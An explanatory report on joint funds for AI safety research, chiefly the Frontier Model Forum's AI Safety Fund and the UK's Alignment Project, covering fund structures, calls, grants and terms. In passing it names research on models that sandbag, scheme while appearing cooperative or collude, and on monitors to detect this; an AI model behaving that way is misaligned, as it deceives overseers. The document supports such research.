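# Joint and pooled funds for AI safety research

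## What is a pooled research fund, and who pays for AI safety research?

A pooled fund combines money from several funders and spends it under one set of decisions. Since 2023, a few joint funds of this general kind have supported AI safety research, with backing from charitable foundations, governments and companies that build AI systems. The two main examples are the AI Safety Fund (AISF) and the Alignment Project. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, set up the AISF with four philanthropic partners in October 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has led the Alignment Project, a grant programme, since July 2025.

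AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour that nobody wanted. Alignment research deals with unwanted behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute describes the aim of alignment research as systems that act according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behaviour. The institute thinks today's methods of training and controlling AI are probably insufficient for much more powerful models.

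In practice, AI safety research is varied. *Request for Proposals* (2025), from the large American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed 21 areas of technical research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some are contests between a team that tries to make a model break its rules and a team that tries to prevent this. Others involve reading a model's internal signals for evidence of misbehaviour, or testing whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is. A few are close to pure mathematics, such as estimating the probability of a failure too rare to appear in any sample of tests.

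### Who pays

AI companies pay for a good deal of this work themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers, who can study models that outsiders have not yet seen.

Outside AI companies, most of the traceable money comes from a few very rich people. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Schmidt Sciences does the same for Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the selection of grants.

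The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a public digest of these and smaller grant-makers, is the best recent source for a total. The rows of its summer 2026 edition add up to about $550m for 2025 and about $1.8bn expected for 2026. Of the 2025 figure, about $400m came from Coefficient Giving, $60m from Longview Philanthropy (which mostly advises wealthy donors), $35m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $10m from Schmidt Sciences.

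Many of the entries behind these sums are best guesses from public announcements, and some money is counted twice because one grant-maker gives to another. The digest covers training courses and policy work as well as research, and leaves out governments and companies. The 2026 figure is much less certain than the other, because a third of it comes from extrapolations for two organisations, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

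Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) supports at least the upward trend. It gives commitments of $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, with more than $1bn to come in 2026. But its earlier essay, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), put philanthropic spending on climate at $9bn to $15bn in 2023, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450m to $750m for AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with $550m in 2025, after the largest donor had doubled its giving. The two counts probably define the field differently. The evidence supports little more precision than "roughly half a billion dollars in 2025, and rising fast".

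Joint funds are small by comparison. The AISF totals a little over $10m, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, and the Alignment Project totals over £27m. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160m for one new research organisation, Resolution, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

The categories of payer also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a programme on "AI resilience", but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on how well the company does. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth would add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. The projection came from a model that nobody outside Coefficient Giving had checked. Chen (2026),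 who founded the grant platform Manifund, notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also hold much of their wealth in AI. If he is right, a fall in the value of AI companies could make three donors to a joint fund poorer at the same time. One commenter on his questions was less worried, because safety money might matter much less if AI companies had crashed.

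Governments also pay for AI safety research. Britain's AISI is the most prominent government funder, and public bodies from Canada and Australia also back the Alignment Project. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, the state is almost the only funder in China. The country has hundreds of billionaires, but its 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and independent safety research has almost no money. For now, the mix of rich donors, companies and public agencies that makes a joint fund possible exists mostly in the West.

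### Three functions and four forms

Every fund needs someone to hold the money, someone to choose projects from the applications, and someone to sign the grant agreement, which is the contract with the researcher's university or institute. The holder pays the researchers and deals with whatever remains if a funder pulls out or the fund closes. The grant agreement sets out what the researchers must report, who owns the results, and whether the researchers may publish freely. Whoever signs it for the fund can stop the payments if something goes wrong.

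A funder working alone does all of this itself. Coefficient Giving had set aside about $40m for its 2025 call and could spend it without anyone else's approval. It asked applicants for a 300-word outline, promised to reply within two weeks, and aimed to decide on full proposals in roughly two months. It made payment conditional on its own legal checks.

Once several funders are involved, they can divide the three functions in different ways. Most arrangements come close to one of four forms.

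| Form | Who holds the money | Who chooses the projects | Who signs the grant agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pot | One funder, for all of them | A joint panel | The funder that holds the pot |
| Aligned funding | Each funder keeps its own | Each funder, from the same applications | Each funder, for the projects it picks |
| Fund run by an intermediary | The intermediary | Reviewers whom the intermediary convenes, on terms the funders set | The intermediary |
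| Private gift to a state programme | The government agency | The agency | The agency |

Suppose a foundation promises £5m, an AI company £3m and a government research agency £2m to a £10m fund for alignment research. A university team then applies for £1m to find out whether the company's model can hide its abilities from testers.

In the single pot, the simplest kind of pooled fund, all three pay into an account that the foundation holds, and a panel with members from each funder ranks the applications. If the panel picks the university team, the foundation has in effect paid £500,000 towards the project, the company £300,000 and the agency £200,000. The company has then helped to pay for an examination of its own product, whether or not its staff would have chosen to.

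Aligned funding (the name has nothing to do with AI alignment) means that several funders share one call and one application process, but each keeps its own money and may make its own choices. The team fills in one form, which all three funders read. The foundation might then pay the whole £1m, or split it with the agency, while the company pays nothing. The company might also like so few of the proposals that it spends only £2m of its £3m, and nobody can make it spend the rest. Until the last agreement is signed, the £10m is only what the funders intend to spend, and by the definition above this is not a pooled fund.

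An intermediary is an organisation that receives, administers or distributes grant money on behalf of the funders. In this form, the three funders each transfer their share to a fourth body, which recruits the reviewers, signs the agreement with the university and sends the payments. The money is usually still in one pot, but none of the funders holds it. The intermediary has its own costs. At a fee of 8 per cent, for example, £800,000 would go on administration and £9.2m would reach researchers. The AISF began this way, with the Meridian Institute as administrator, before the Forum took over the job itself.

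These forms can easily overlap, as in an October 2026 fund for mathematics. According to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), the three organisations committed a combined $15m to help mathematicians deal with the arrival of AI in their subject. Anthropic and OpenAI contributed $5m each. The Simons Foundation manages and awards the money, so it is both the companies' partner and their intermediary.

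With a private gift to a state programme, the foundation and the company give their £8m to the government agency, which adds £2m and runs the competition under its normal rules for public money. The agency supplies a fifth of the money and makes all the decisions, subject to any conditions the donors attached to their gifts. The Alignment Project is the leading example in AI safety of private money joining a state-led programme.

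The most common condition donors attach is earmarking, which restricts their money to a stated theme, place or type of recipient. Suppose the company requires that its £3m pay only for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. If the panel would have spent £4m on interpretability anyway, the earmark has no effect. If the panel likes only £1.8m worth of such proposals, the fund must either leave the other £1.2m unspent or give it to weaker interpretability projects ahead of better ones on other subjects.

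Some contributions are in kind, meaning support other than money, such as cloud computing credits or staff time. If the company's £3m turned out to be £1m in cash and £2m in credits on its servers, the fund could still advertise £10m but would have only £8m for salaries. A team that trains models might find the credits very useful, but a theorist would have little use for them. Announcements often combine cash and in-kind support in one figure. For example, Anthropic's $5m for the mathematicians covered "funding, compute, and Claude access" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model).

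### Reasons to join, and the price

The most practical reason for joining is that a pooled fund needs fewer reviews. If 200 teams apply to the invented fund and each application needs three expert readers, that makes 600 reviews. If the foundation, the company and the agency ran separate calls and the same 200 teams applied to each, they would need 1,800. Expert readers are scarce, and so are grant-makers. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety and considers staff time the main limit on what it can do. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists two such staff at Schmidt Sciences and two at the OpenAI Foundation, and estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250m in 2026.

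The size of a fund also affects who applies. The Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1m, and sometimes more. With grants of £1m, the agency in the example could support only two projects from its own £2m. A call that small would hardly attract a researcher from another field, while a £10m call would be worth a professor's attention.

Pooled funds can also give donors access to expertise. A donor who backs the Alignment Project benefits from an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Coefficient Giving directs donors who want to give through a single fund towards options such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund that moves quickly to fill gaps. That fund also backs the Alignment Project, so some of the Alignment Project's money has already passed through another pooled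 fund.

A foundation's trustees may also be reluctant to fund a speculative project, but pooling makes the decision easier to defend. An expert panel chose the project, other respected funders are backing it, and a foundation that put up half of a £1m grant loses only £500,000 if the project fails.

Pooled funds also have three drawbacks, and the most obvious is delay. Before the hypothetical fund can open, three sets of lawyers must agree on who owns the results and what happens if a member leaves. A single funder can move much faster. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and that it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10m for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. It presumably picked that example because it was unusually fast.

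Joint decisions also involve compromise. A proposal that the foundation scores at 10 and its two partners at 3 averages 5.3, and so ranks below one that all three score at 6. Coefficient Giving has argued for keeping several independent donors in the field, partly because they make different bets. It admits it was slow to recognize that technical safety research had become more valuable, and says it was glad the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. Because a policy group's influence depends on who visibly pays for it, Coefficient Giving usually advises donors to such groups on their separate giving instead of creating pooled funds.

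The last drawback is that it is less clear who is responsible for a decision. Suppose the example fund turns down the team that wanted to test the company's model. The foundation can refer the team to the panel, the panel can cite the terms of the call, and the company can point out that it put in only 30 per cent of the money.

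## How did the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund work, and what became of it?

The AISF grew partly out of voluntary commitments on AI that the Forum's members signed at the White House in 2023, which included a pledge to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, published on 25 October 2023, the members called the fund an important part of keeping that pledge. The fund would pay independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups to develop ways of testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

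Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with four philanthropic partners, announced a commitment of over $10m to the AI Safety Fund (AISF). The partners were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to a footnote in OpenAI's copy of the announcement, *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the Packard Foundation planned to contribute but had not formally committed the money. The Forum still lists Packard among the fund's supporters, so the money presumably arrived. OpenAI also expected further contributions from other partners. If any came, they did not change the Forum's description of the AISF, which is still a fund of "$10 million+".

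The fund's first administrator was the Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit consultancy founded in 1997 that had worked mostly on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. It administered the fund under the name Meridian Prime. Meridian knew how to run a process but was not well known in AI, and in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) it told its partners that it would draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies.

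The Forum planned for an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience to support Meridian, which gave company staff a formal role in the fund from the start. Meridian's note calls it an "Advisory Board", probably by mistake, since the Forum had announced a board of that name to guide its own strategy. Neither organisation named the committee's members when it announced the fund, and the Forum did not name them when it announced grants.

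### The invited round

The funders had expected to publish a call for proposals within a few months. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached itself. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that "solicited grantees" would work on new ways to evaluate frontier models, including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find out what can go wrong).

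An invited round is a sensible way for a new fund to start, because nobody has to write a long call or read many applications, and the fund can support people whose work it already knows. But it excludes anyone the fund has not heard of, and outsiders cannot compare the winners with rejected applications. In April the Forum gave neither names nor amounts. It promised to publish the names on the fund's website in July and the research results later.

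The first open calls came on 18 November 2024, almost 13 months after the launch. Meridian seems to have spent at least part of that time on the review process. The November calls carry a leftover page header from a May 2024 draft of "terms of reference" for technical review.

### The open calls and their rules

Meridian Prime issued three calls for proposals in four weeks. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity was for research on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon and how to prevent this. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity, published the same day, was for tests of how well AI can carry out cyberattacks, studies of how much it helps human attackers and defenders, and better forecasts of its effects. On 16 December, Meridian Prime added the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence instead of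 only answering questions. This call also covered synthetic media, such as AI-generated images and video, and ways to label it so people can tell where it came from.

| | Biosecurity and cybersecurity | AI agents and synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 November 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| Deadline | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Size of grant | $350,000 to $600,000 | Up to $500,000 |
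| Length of project | One year or less | One year or less |
| Number of grants planned | 8 to 10 across the two topics | Not stated |

Academic laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply if they met the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirmed in advance that they could sign its standard grant agreement. This confirmation could avoid months of contract negotiation with university lawyers after the funder has chosen a project.

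From the first round onwards, the fund supported only work on deployed versions of frontier models, and this rule shaped the portfolio more than any other. The calls for proposals linked to the Forum's definition of a frontier model. Roughly, this is a general-purpose model that does better than every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk abilities.

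This rule makes the results apply to systems people use. Researchers can also buy access to most deployed models, so they do not depend on a company's goodwill, and other teams can repeat their tests. But the rule kept the fund away from models that companies had built but not yet released, the stage when a warning would be most useful. It also left little room for theory, or for experiments on small models that researchers train to understand a problem. Several of the 21 areas in Coefficient Giving's 2025 call would have fit the rule badly, including the nearly mathematical work on estimating the chance of very rare failures.

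Meridian applied the rule less strictly in biosecurity. The cybersecurity and agent calls required projects to focus on frontier models "and their deployed versions". The biosecurity call also allowed work on applications of frontier models and on relevant tools, such as biodesign tools, which are AI systems that help scientists design proteins and other biological material. This exception was reasonable because some of the biological risk may come from specialised tools rather than general-purpose models.

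Like the rule on deployed models, the one-year limit favored work such as building a benchmark or running a study with human participants, which a team can finish in a year. A year is hardly enough to train a doctoral student or follow an uncertain idea through several failures. The $350,000 minimum in two of the calls was enough for a small team but too much for many people working alone.

Reviewers judged the proposals on eight published criteria:

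- **Impact:** whether the work could improve safety measures in practice.
- **Feasibility:** whether the plan had a clear timeline, with milestones and answers to likely problems.
- **Relevance:** whether the research applied directly to frontier models.
- **Peer review:** how the team would get feedback from other researchers and let them check its findings.
- **Technical qualifications:** the team's record in AI safety and in the subject of the call.
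- **Ethics:** how the team would handle sensitive data and any dangerous discovery.
- **Equity:** how the project would advance equity and diversity in the research community.
- **Accessibility:** whether the team would release its work openly, or had a good reason not to.

Meridian did not publish the weight of each criterion, so applicants could not know whether a strong idea from an unknown team would beat a modest one from a well-known team. The calls allowed teams without a track record to win funding if their projects were especially promising and well defined, and Meridian suggested that such teams recruit experienced advisers.

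Two of the criteria, openness and ethics, can conflict in this field, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with a biological attack might also help an attacker. To handle this, Meridian made open release the default and asked teams to justify any limits on access.

Applicants could also let Meridian share their proposals with other philanthropists, so a good proposal that the AISF could not afford might find money elsewhere. This is a cheap way for a small fund to have a larger effect, but Meridian and the Forum have not reported whether any project found a funder this way.

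### Eleven grants

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, dated 11 December 2025, named 11 recipients, who had received more than $5m in total. They were chosen from over 100 proposals, so at most about one in nine succeeded. If the average request was $450,000, which is a guess based on the limits in the calls for proposals, applicants asked for at least $45m, roughly nine times what the fund gave out.

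The Forum published project titles but did not say which of the three calls each project came under, so the grouping below is based on the titles and each recipient's usual work.

| Topic | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | AI-based detection of "protein mimetic" biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks |
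| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Comparison of people doing security work with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of human performance, on industrial control systems |
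| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Tests of the cyber risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by agents |
| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of AI agents |
| Unclear | FAR.AI | Measurement of the "safety-adversary gap" in large language models |

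That makes four grants on biosecurity, three on cybersecurity, three on agents and one that could belong to more than one call. The categories overlap, because the SecureBio and Illinois projects both test agents. On this count, biosecurity and cybersecurity together got seven or eight grants, compared with the eight to ten planned. No title mentions synthetic media, although the Forum listed it among the topics of the calls.

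Seven of the 11 titles describe a measurement, such as a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or a comparison of people with and without AI help. The biosecurity call also invited work on removing dangerous knowledge from a model and on safeguards that users cannot strip out of a model they have downloaded, but neither appears in the titles. The fund may not have received strong proposals on those subjects. But the result is close to what the funders described in 2023, when they made evaluations and red-teaming the fund's main purpose.

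Apollo Research's project fits the rule on deployed models particularly well. Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. A "black box" monitor looks for signs of scheming in what an AI system does and writes, without access to its internal workings. Outsiders who study a commercial model usually have to work this way, since most companies do not give them that access.

Four of the recipients are universities, and the rest are nonprofits and companies. Several, such as Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, already specialised in AI safety or biosecurity. Morgan State, a historically Black university in Baltimore, is less well known in AI safety. Without a list of unsuccessful applicants, it is hard to tell whether the criteria on equity and track record made much difference.

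Applicants had 63 days to write biosecurity and cybersecurity proposals, then waited 325 days, or nearly 11 months, from the deadline on 20 January 2025 to the announcement of results. Applicants to the agent call waited 314 days. Coefficient Giving, by comparison, aimed to decide on full proposals in about two months.

These figures probably overstate how long the winners waited. They had received their money by December, so they must have signed agreements earlier. The Frontier Model Forum also lists a news item from 13 June 2025 about grant-making on AI and biology, so some biosecurity applicants may have heard by then. Still, a long gap matters more in AI than in most subjects. A model released in January 2025 was almost 11 months old when the Forum announced the grants, and would be nearly two years old at the end of a one-year project that started that December. By then it would probably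 no longer count as a frontier model under the Forum's definition. Teams could switch to newer models during a project, and sensible ones presumably did, but they might have to revise their budget and test design.

### Meridian closes and the Forum takes over

The closure of the Meridian Institute explains part of the delay. On 12 May 2025, 16 weeks after the first deadline, Meridian (2025) announced that it was closing. It described a financial crisis, with less new work coming in and a hard funding climate for American nonprofits. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, also blamed recent policy changes. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff, try to move some projects to other organisations and finish winding down by the end of September. The Forum dates the announcement to June 2025, but Meridian's own statement is dated 12 May.

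Nothing in Meridian's account suggests that the AISF caused the trouble or did anything wrong. The fund had a commitment of over $10m, but its administrator ran out of money for its own reasons. Using an intermediary shields a fund from some of its funders' influence but exposes it to the intermediary's finances. When the administrator's money ran out, the AISF had received more than 100 proposals and had made no public decision on any of them.

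The fund went to the Forum rather than to another independent administrator or a philanthropic partner that already made grants, such as Schmidt Sciences. According to a notice on the fund's website, which survives in an unofficial copy, the fund would benefit from the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. The notice also told applicants that the Forum would announce the results of the recent calls.

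There was a practical case for this choice. The Forum knew the fund, its staff understood the technical subject, and applicants were waiting. A new administrator would have needed a contract with eight funders and time to learn the work. The Forum could also tell more easily than an institute with a background in food systems which problems the companies were finding hardest.

But the change removed the separation in the original design. Until the handover, the Frontier Model Forum described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime"; it now says it manages the fund directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists six members of the Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund's manager therefore also answers to Amazon and Meta, although neither is on the Forum's list of the fund's supporters. In the 2024 calls,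 Meridian had promised applicants that criticism of the funders would not count against them, and the Forum inherited that promise.

How much this affected the 11 grants depends on who chose them and when. Meridian had 16 weeks between the first deadline and its closure notice, enough time for reviewers to score 100 proposals. If the reviewers had finished by then, the Forum may have done little more than sign agreements and send payments. Otherwise the Forum, an industry body, may have made the final choices about research on its members' products. In December it credited "a rigorous review process" without naming the reviewers or saying when they decided. The grants themselves are consistent with either account, and several could produce results that embarrass the companies.

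### The money that remains

The funders have not said how much each of them contributed, or whether any of the support was in kind. If the eight had split the $10m equally, each would have given $1.25m, and the AISF would have been half corporate and half charitable. But the companies could have paid most of it or only a small part.

The spending figures are nearly as vague. The grants announced in 2025 averaged at least $455,000, but the Forum did not publish individual amounts. If every grant stayed within the $600,000 limit, the round cost between about $5m and $6.6m. On a total of $10m, that leaves between $3.4m and $5m for the invited round of 2024, Meridian's costs and any unspent money. The remainder may be a little higher, since the total was "over" $10m. The Forum has not given the cost of the 2024 round or Meridian's fee in its announcements, so the unspent balance could be a few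 million dollars or very little.

The Forum plans to use the balance to support "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. This sounds more like commissioning research than like the open calls of 2024. A fund with one or two million dollars left could sensibly pick a few specific problems and pay a good team to solve each, rather than hold another competition in which most of a hundred applicants would be rejected. Commissioning would also give the Forum more say over what researchers study, because deciding what counts as a bottleneck largely determines which research gets funded.

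The Forum has not said which bottlenecks it has in mind, how it will pick the teams or whether the advisory committee still exists. As of late August 2026, the fund's page listed no new calls, grants or contributions since the December 2025 announcement. If the 11 projects started around the time of that announcement and keep to the one-year limit, they should finish by about the end of 2026.

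## How does the UK's Alignment Project combine public, company and charitable money?

The Alignment Project is more than three times the size of the AISF and has twice as many backers. Researchers apply through the online portal of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry.

In August 2026 AISI listed 16 backers on the programme's home page, *The Alignment Project*. Six are public bodies or research organisations: AISI, its counterparts in Canada and Australia, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation (Britain's main public funder of research) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British state agency for speculative projects). Four are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The other six are charitable funders and investors: Schmidt Sciences,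 the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

The government announces one total for all this money, but the advice that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave applicants in 2025 describes something closer to aligned funding, in which each funder keeps its own money. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". On the project's website, under *How to apply*, AISI explained that its own grant agreement was standard and not negotiable, while other funders might set different terms. In its answers to applicants' questions, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI recommended one length for projects it funded "directly" and another for the programme in general, which suggests that the money is not all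 held in one account.

The terms therefore depended on whose money a project received:

| | AISI's own money | Other grant funders | Venture investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | A grant | A grant, computing credits or both | Investment in exchange for shares |
| Who can receive it | Mainly universities and nonprofits | Universities and nonprofits; some funders also accept companies | Companies |
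| Recommended length | 4 to 6 months | 6 to 24 months | Not stated |
| Contract | Standard, with no negotiation | Each funder may set its own | Ordinary venture capital terms |
| Publishing | Standard grant rules | Depends on the funder and the project | Possible limits on commercially sensitive results |

The short limit on AISI's own projects probably comes from the government's budget cycle. A four-month project that began in late November 2025 would end around 31 March, the last day of the financial year. AISI did not distinguish the two sets of rules clearly. It wrote in its *Cost Guidance*, which covered every applicant, that projects would last "4 to 6 months only", and someone at its information webinar thought the range was 4 to 18 months.

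Aligned funders often read applications separately, but the Alignment Project's partners left most of the work to AISI. It ran the portal, drew up the shortlist and published the research agenda. AISI acknowledged in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that the agenda leaned towards subjects its own teams and collaborators had worked on.

OpenAI's large contribution more closely resembles another of the four forms, a private gift to a state programme. The company says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that can receive a grant. Renaissance Philanthropy acts as an intermediary by supporting the administration of OpenAI's grant. OpenAI does not explain whether the money goes to AISI or straight from Renaissance Philanthropy to the researchers, so it is unclear who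 signs the agreements for the projects it pays for.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a game theorist at a Canadian university wanted £400,000 in summer 2025 to spend a year studying whether two AI systems that check each other's answers might learn to collude. Applications to the Alignment Project opened on 30 July and closed on 10 September.

Almost any university or registered nonprofit in the world was eligible, as were some companies. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, so a doctoral student could usually join a team but not lead one. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI might find an organisation to receive the money on their behalf. Applicants agreed to give AISI and its partners any information they needed for background checks, and both AISI and the partners reserved the right to remove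 an application that failed the checks.

She then wrote an expression of interest, a short first application with up to 500 words on the problem and her approach, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. She also listed up to five relevant publications or other results by her team. The short format suited the programme's aim of attracting people from other fields, because a game theorist could find out whether her idea interested anyone in AI safety without spending a month on a full proposal.

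After checks on the university's registration and finances, the application went to AISI's research sponsors. These are specialists who first judge the short applications and later advise the applicants who get through. They used five criteria, and an application had to pass all of them:

- The research had to be relevant to alignment, and preferably to one of AISI's listed priorities.
- The plan had to be feasible within the proposed time and budget.
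- The idea had to be new, and more than a small improvement on existing work.
- The results had to be "actionable", meaning that AI developers or regulators could do something with them.
- The team had to have the skills, record and resources to deliver.

Proposals had to pass every criterion, so a strong score for originality could not make up for a weak score on feasibility. This probably made the process more cautious than the invitation to newcomers suggests. The game theorist might have trouble with the fourth criterion, because a theorem about collusion can take years to affect how people build AI systems. However, AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiments, and that it would consider both immediate and long-term effects.

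AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome on 17 September, a week after the deadline. It received over 800 applications of up to 1,200 words each, so reviewers had up to about 960,000 words to read, though they could have started on the early applications in August.

If the sponsors liked her idea, AISI would assign her one of them, and the two would spend about four weeks rewriting it as a full application, due on 15 October. The sponsor could help her narrow the question, improve the method, spot risks and adjust the budget, and would check the final version before she submitted it. For someone new to AI, this help may have been almost as valuable as the money, because she would have learned what alignment researchers already knew about collusion between models and which version of her question they most wanted answered. But her proposal would also move towards her sponsor's view of what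 matters.

AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full applications to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who has spent weeks on a proposal will naturally want it to win. It also did not allow sponsors to tell applicants the result. The panel made recommendations, individual funders could add their own scores, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI did not name the members of the panel or the board in its guidance.

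It also did not explain how the funders' scores related to the panel's. Suppose the panel ranked the game theorist tenth, but no funder with money for year-long projects liked her proposal. AISI could have paid for a shorter version itself, persuaded a partner to reconsider, or dropped the project. If all the money had been in a single pot, her rank alone would have decided whether she was funded.

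### How many succeeded

AISI reported the results of the first round on 20 February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The round drew at least 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

| Stage | Applications | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Over 800 | | |
| Shortlisted for a full application | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
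| Funded | 60 | 59.4% | At most 7.5% |

About one applicant in 13 received a grant, compared with about one in nine in the AISF's open calls. The comparison slightly favours the AISF, because a short expression of interest takes much less effort than a full proposal and so attracts more applicants with little chance of success.

The two-stage process saved a lot of work. Around 700 teams were rejected after writing only about three pages. Another 41 were rejected after writing a full application, for which they had free advice from an expert. A single-stage call with the same number of winners would have left about 740 teams with a rejected full proposal.

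But it also means that AISI's own researchers made most of the decisions. About 95 per cent of the rejections came at the first stage, before the independent panel saw any applications. Geoffrey Irving (2025), AISI's chief scientist at the time, wrote on Bluesky that he and the institute's alignment team had reviewed all 800 applications. The panel could protect only shortlisted applicants from a biased sponsor. Applicants rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback, so they had little chance of spotting a mistake.

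The projects AISI chose are very different from the AISF's collection of benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Part of their project concerns "memory design", the idea that developers could influence an AI system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. With today's methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. If their approach works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from simple but badly behaved solutions.

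LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Alignment Project adviser Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. None of these three projects would have easily met the AISF's rule that research must concern deployed frontier models.

The winners came from fewer countries than the applicants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the 60 projects in eight countries, so at least 34 of the 42 countries with applicants had no winners. That may reflect where experienced researchers are, since AISI warned that applicants without evidence of relevant work were less likely to succeed.

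AISI planned to tell full applicants the result between 5 and 19 November 2025. The public announcement came three months later than planned and 163 days after the first deadline, about half the AISF's 325 days. Some winners may have heard privately before the announcement. The search for more money seems to explain at least part of the delay, because Irving was still appealing for funders on 27 November.

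### What a successful applicant agrees to

If the game theorist won, the agreement would be between her university and her funder or funders, and she would not be a party to it. If she took a job at another university, the agreement would end and she could not take the money with her. This is a real risk for a year-long project in a field where people often change jobs.

The programme covers the full eligible cost of a project, normally between £50,000 and £1m. Eligible costs include salaries, small equipment, software, travel and overheads (the general costs of running a university or institute). Hosts can claim 20 per cent of labour costs for overheads with no further paperwork, or calculate their own figure and have AISI check it. If £300,000 of her £400,000 went on salaries, the 20 per cent rate would give the university £60,000 and leave £40,000 for everything else.

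AISI did not let applicants budget for unexpected costs. It also required foreign applicants to convert their budgets into pounds at the exchange rate on the day they applied, and it pays in pounds. If the pound then fell by 5 per cent against the Canadian dollar, a Canadian researcher's university would have to cover the shortfall, or she would have to do less research.

Grants are paid monthly in arrears (after the work is done), and payment depends on reports that the project is reaching its milestones. On an even budget, her project would spend about £33,000 a month. If each payment took a month to arrive, the university would have spent about £67,000 before receiving the first one. A large university could easily cover that, but a new nonprofit with three employees could run out of cash, and AISI promised a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. Payment in arrears is common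 with public money because it is easier to withhold a payment than to recover one, but it fits poorly with the aim of bringing new organisations into the field.

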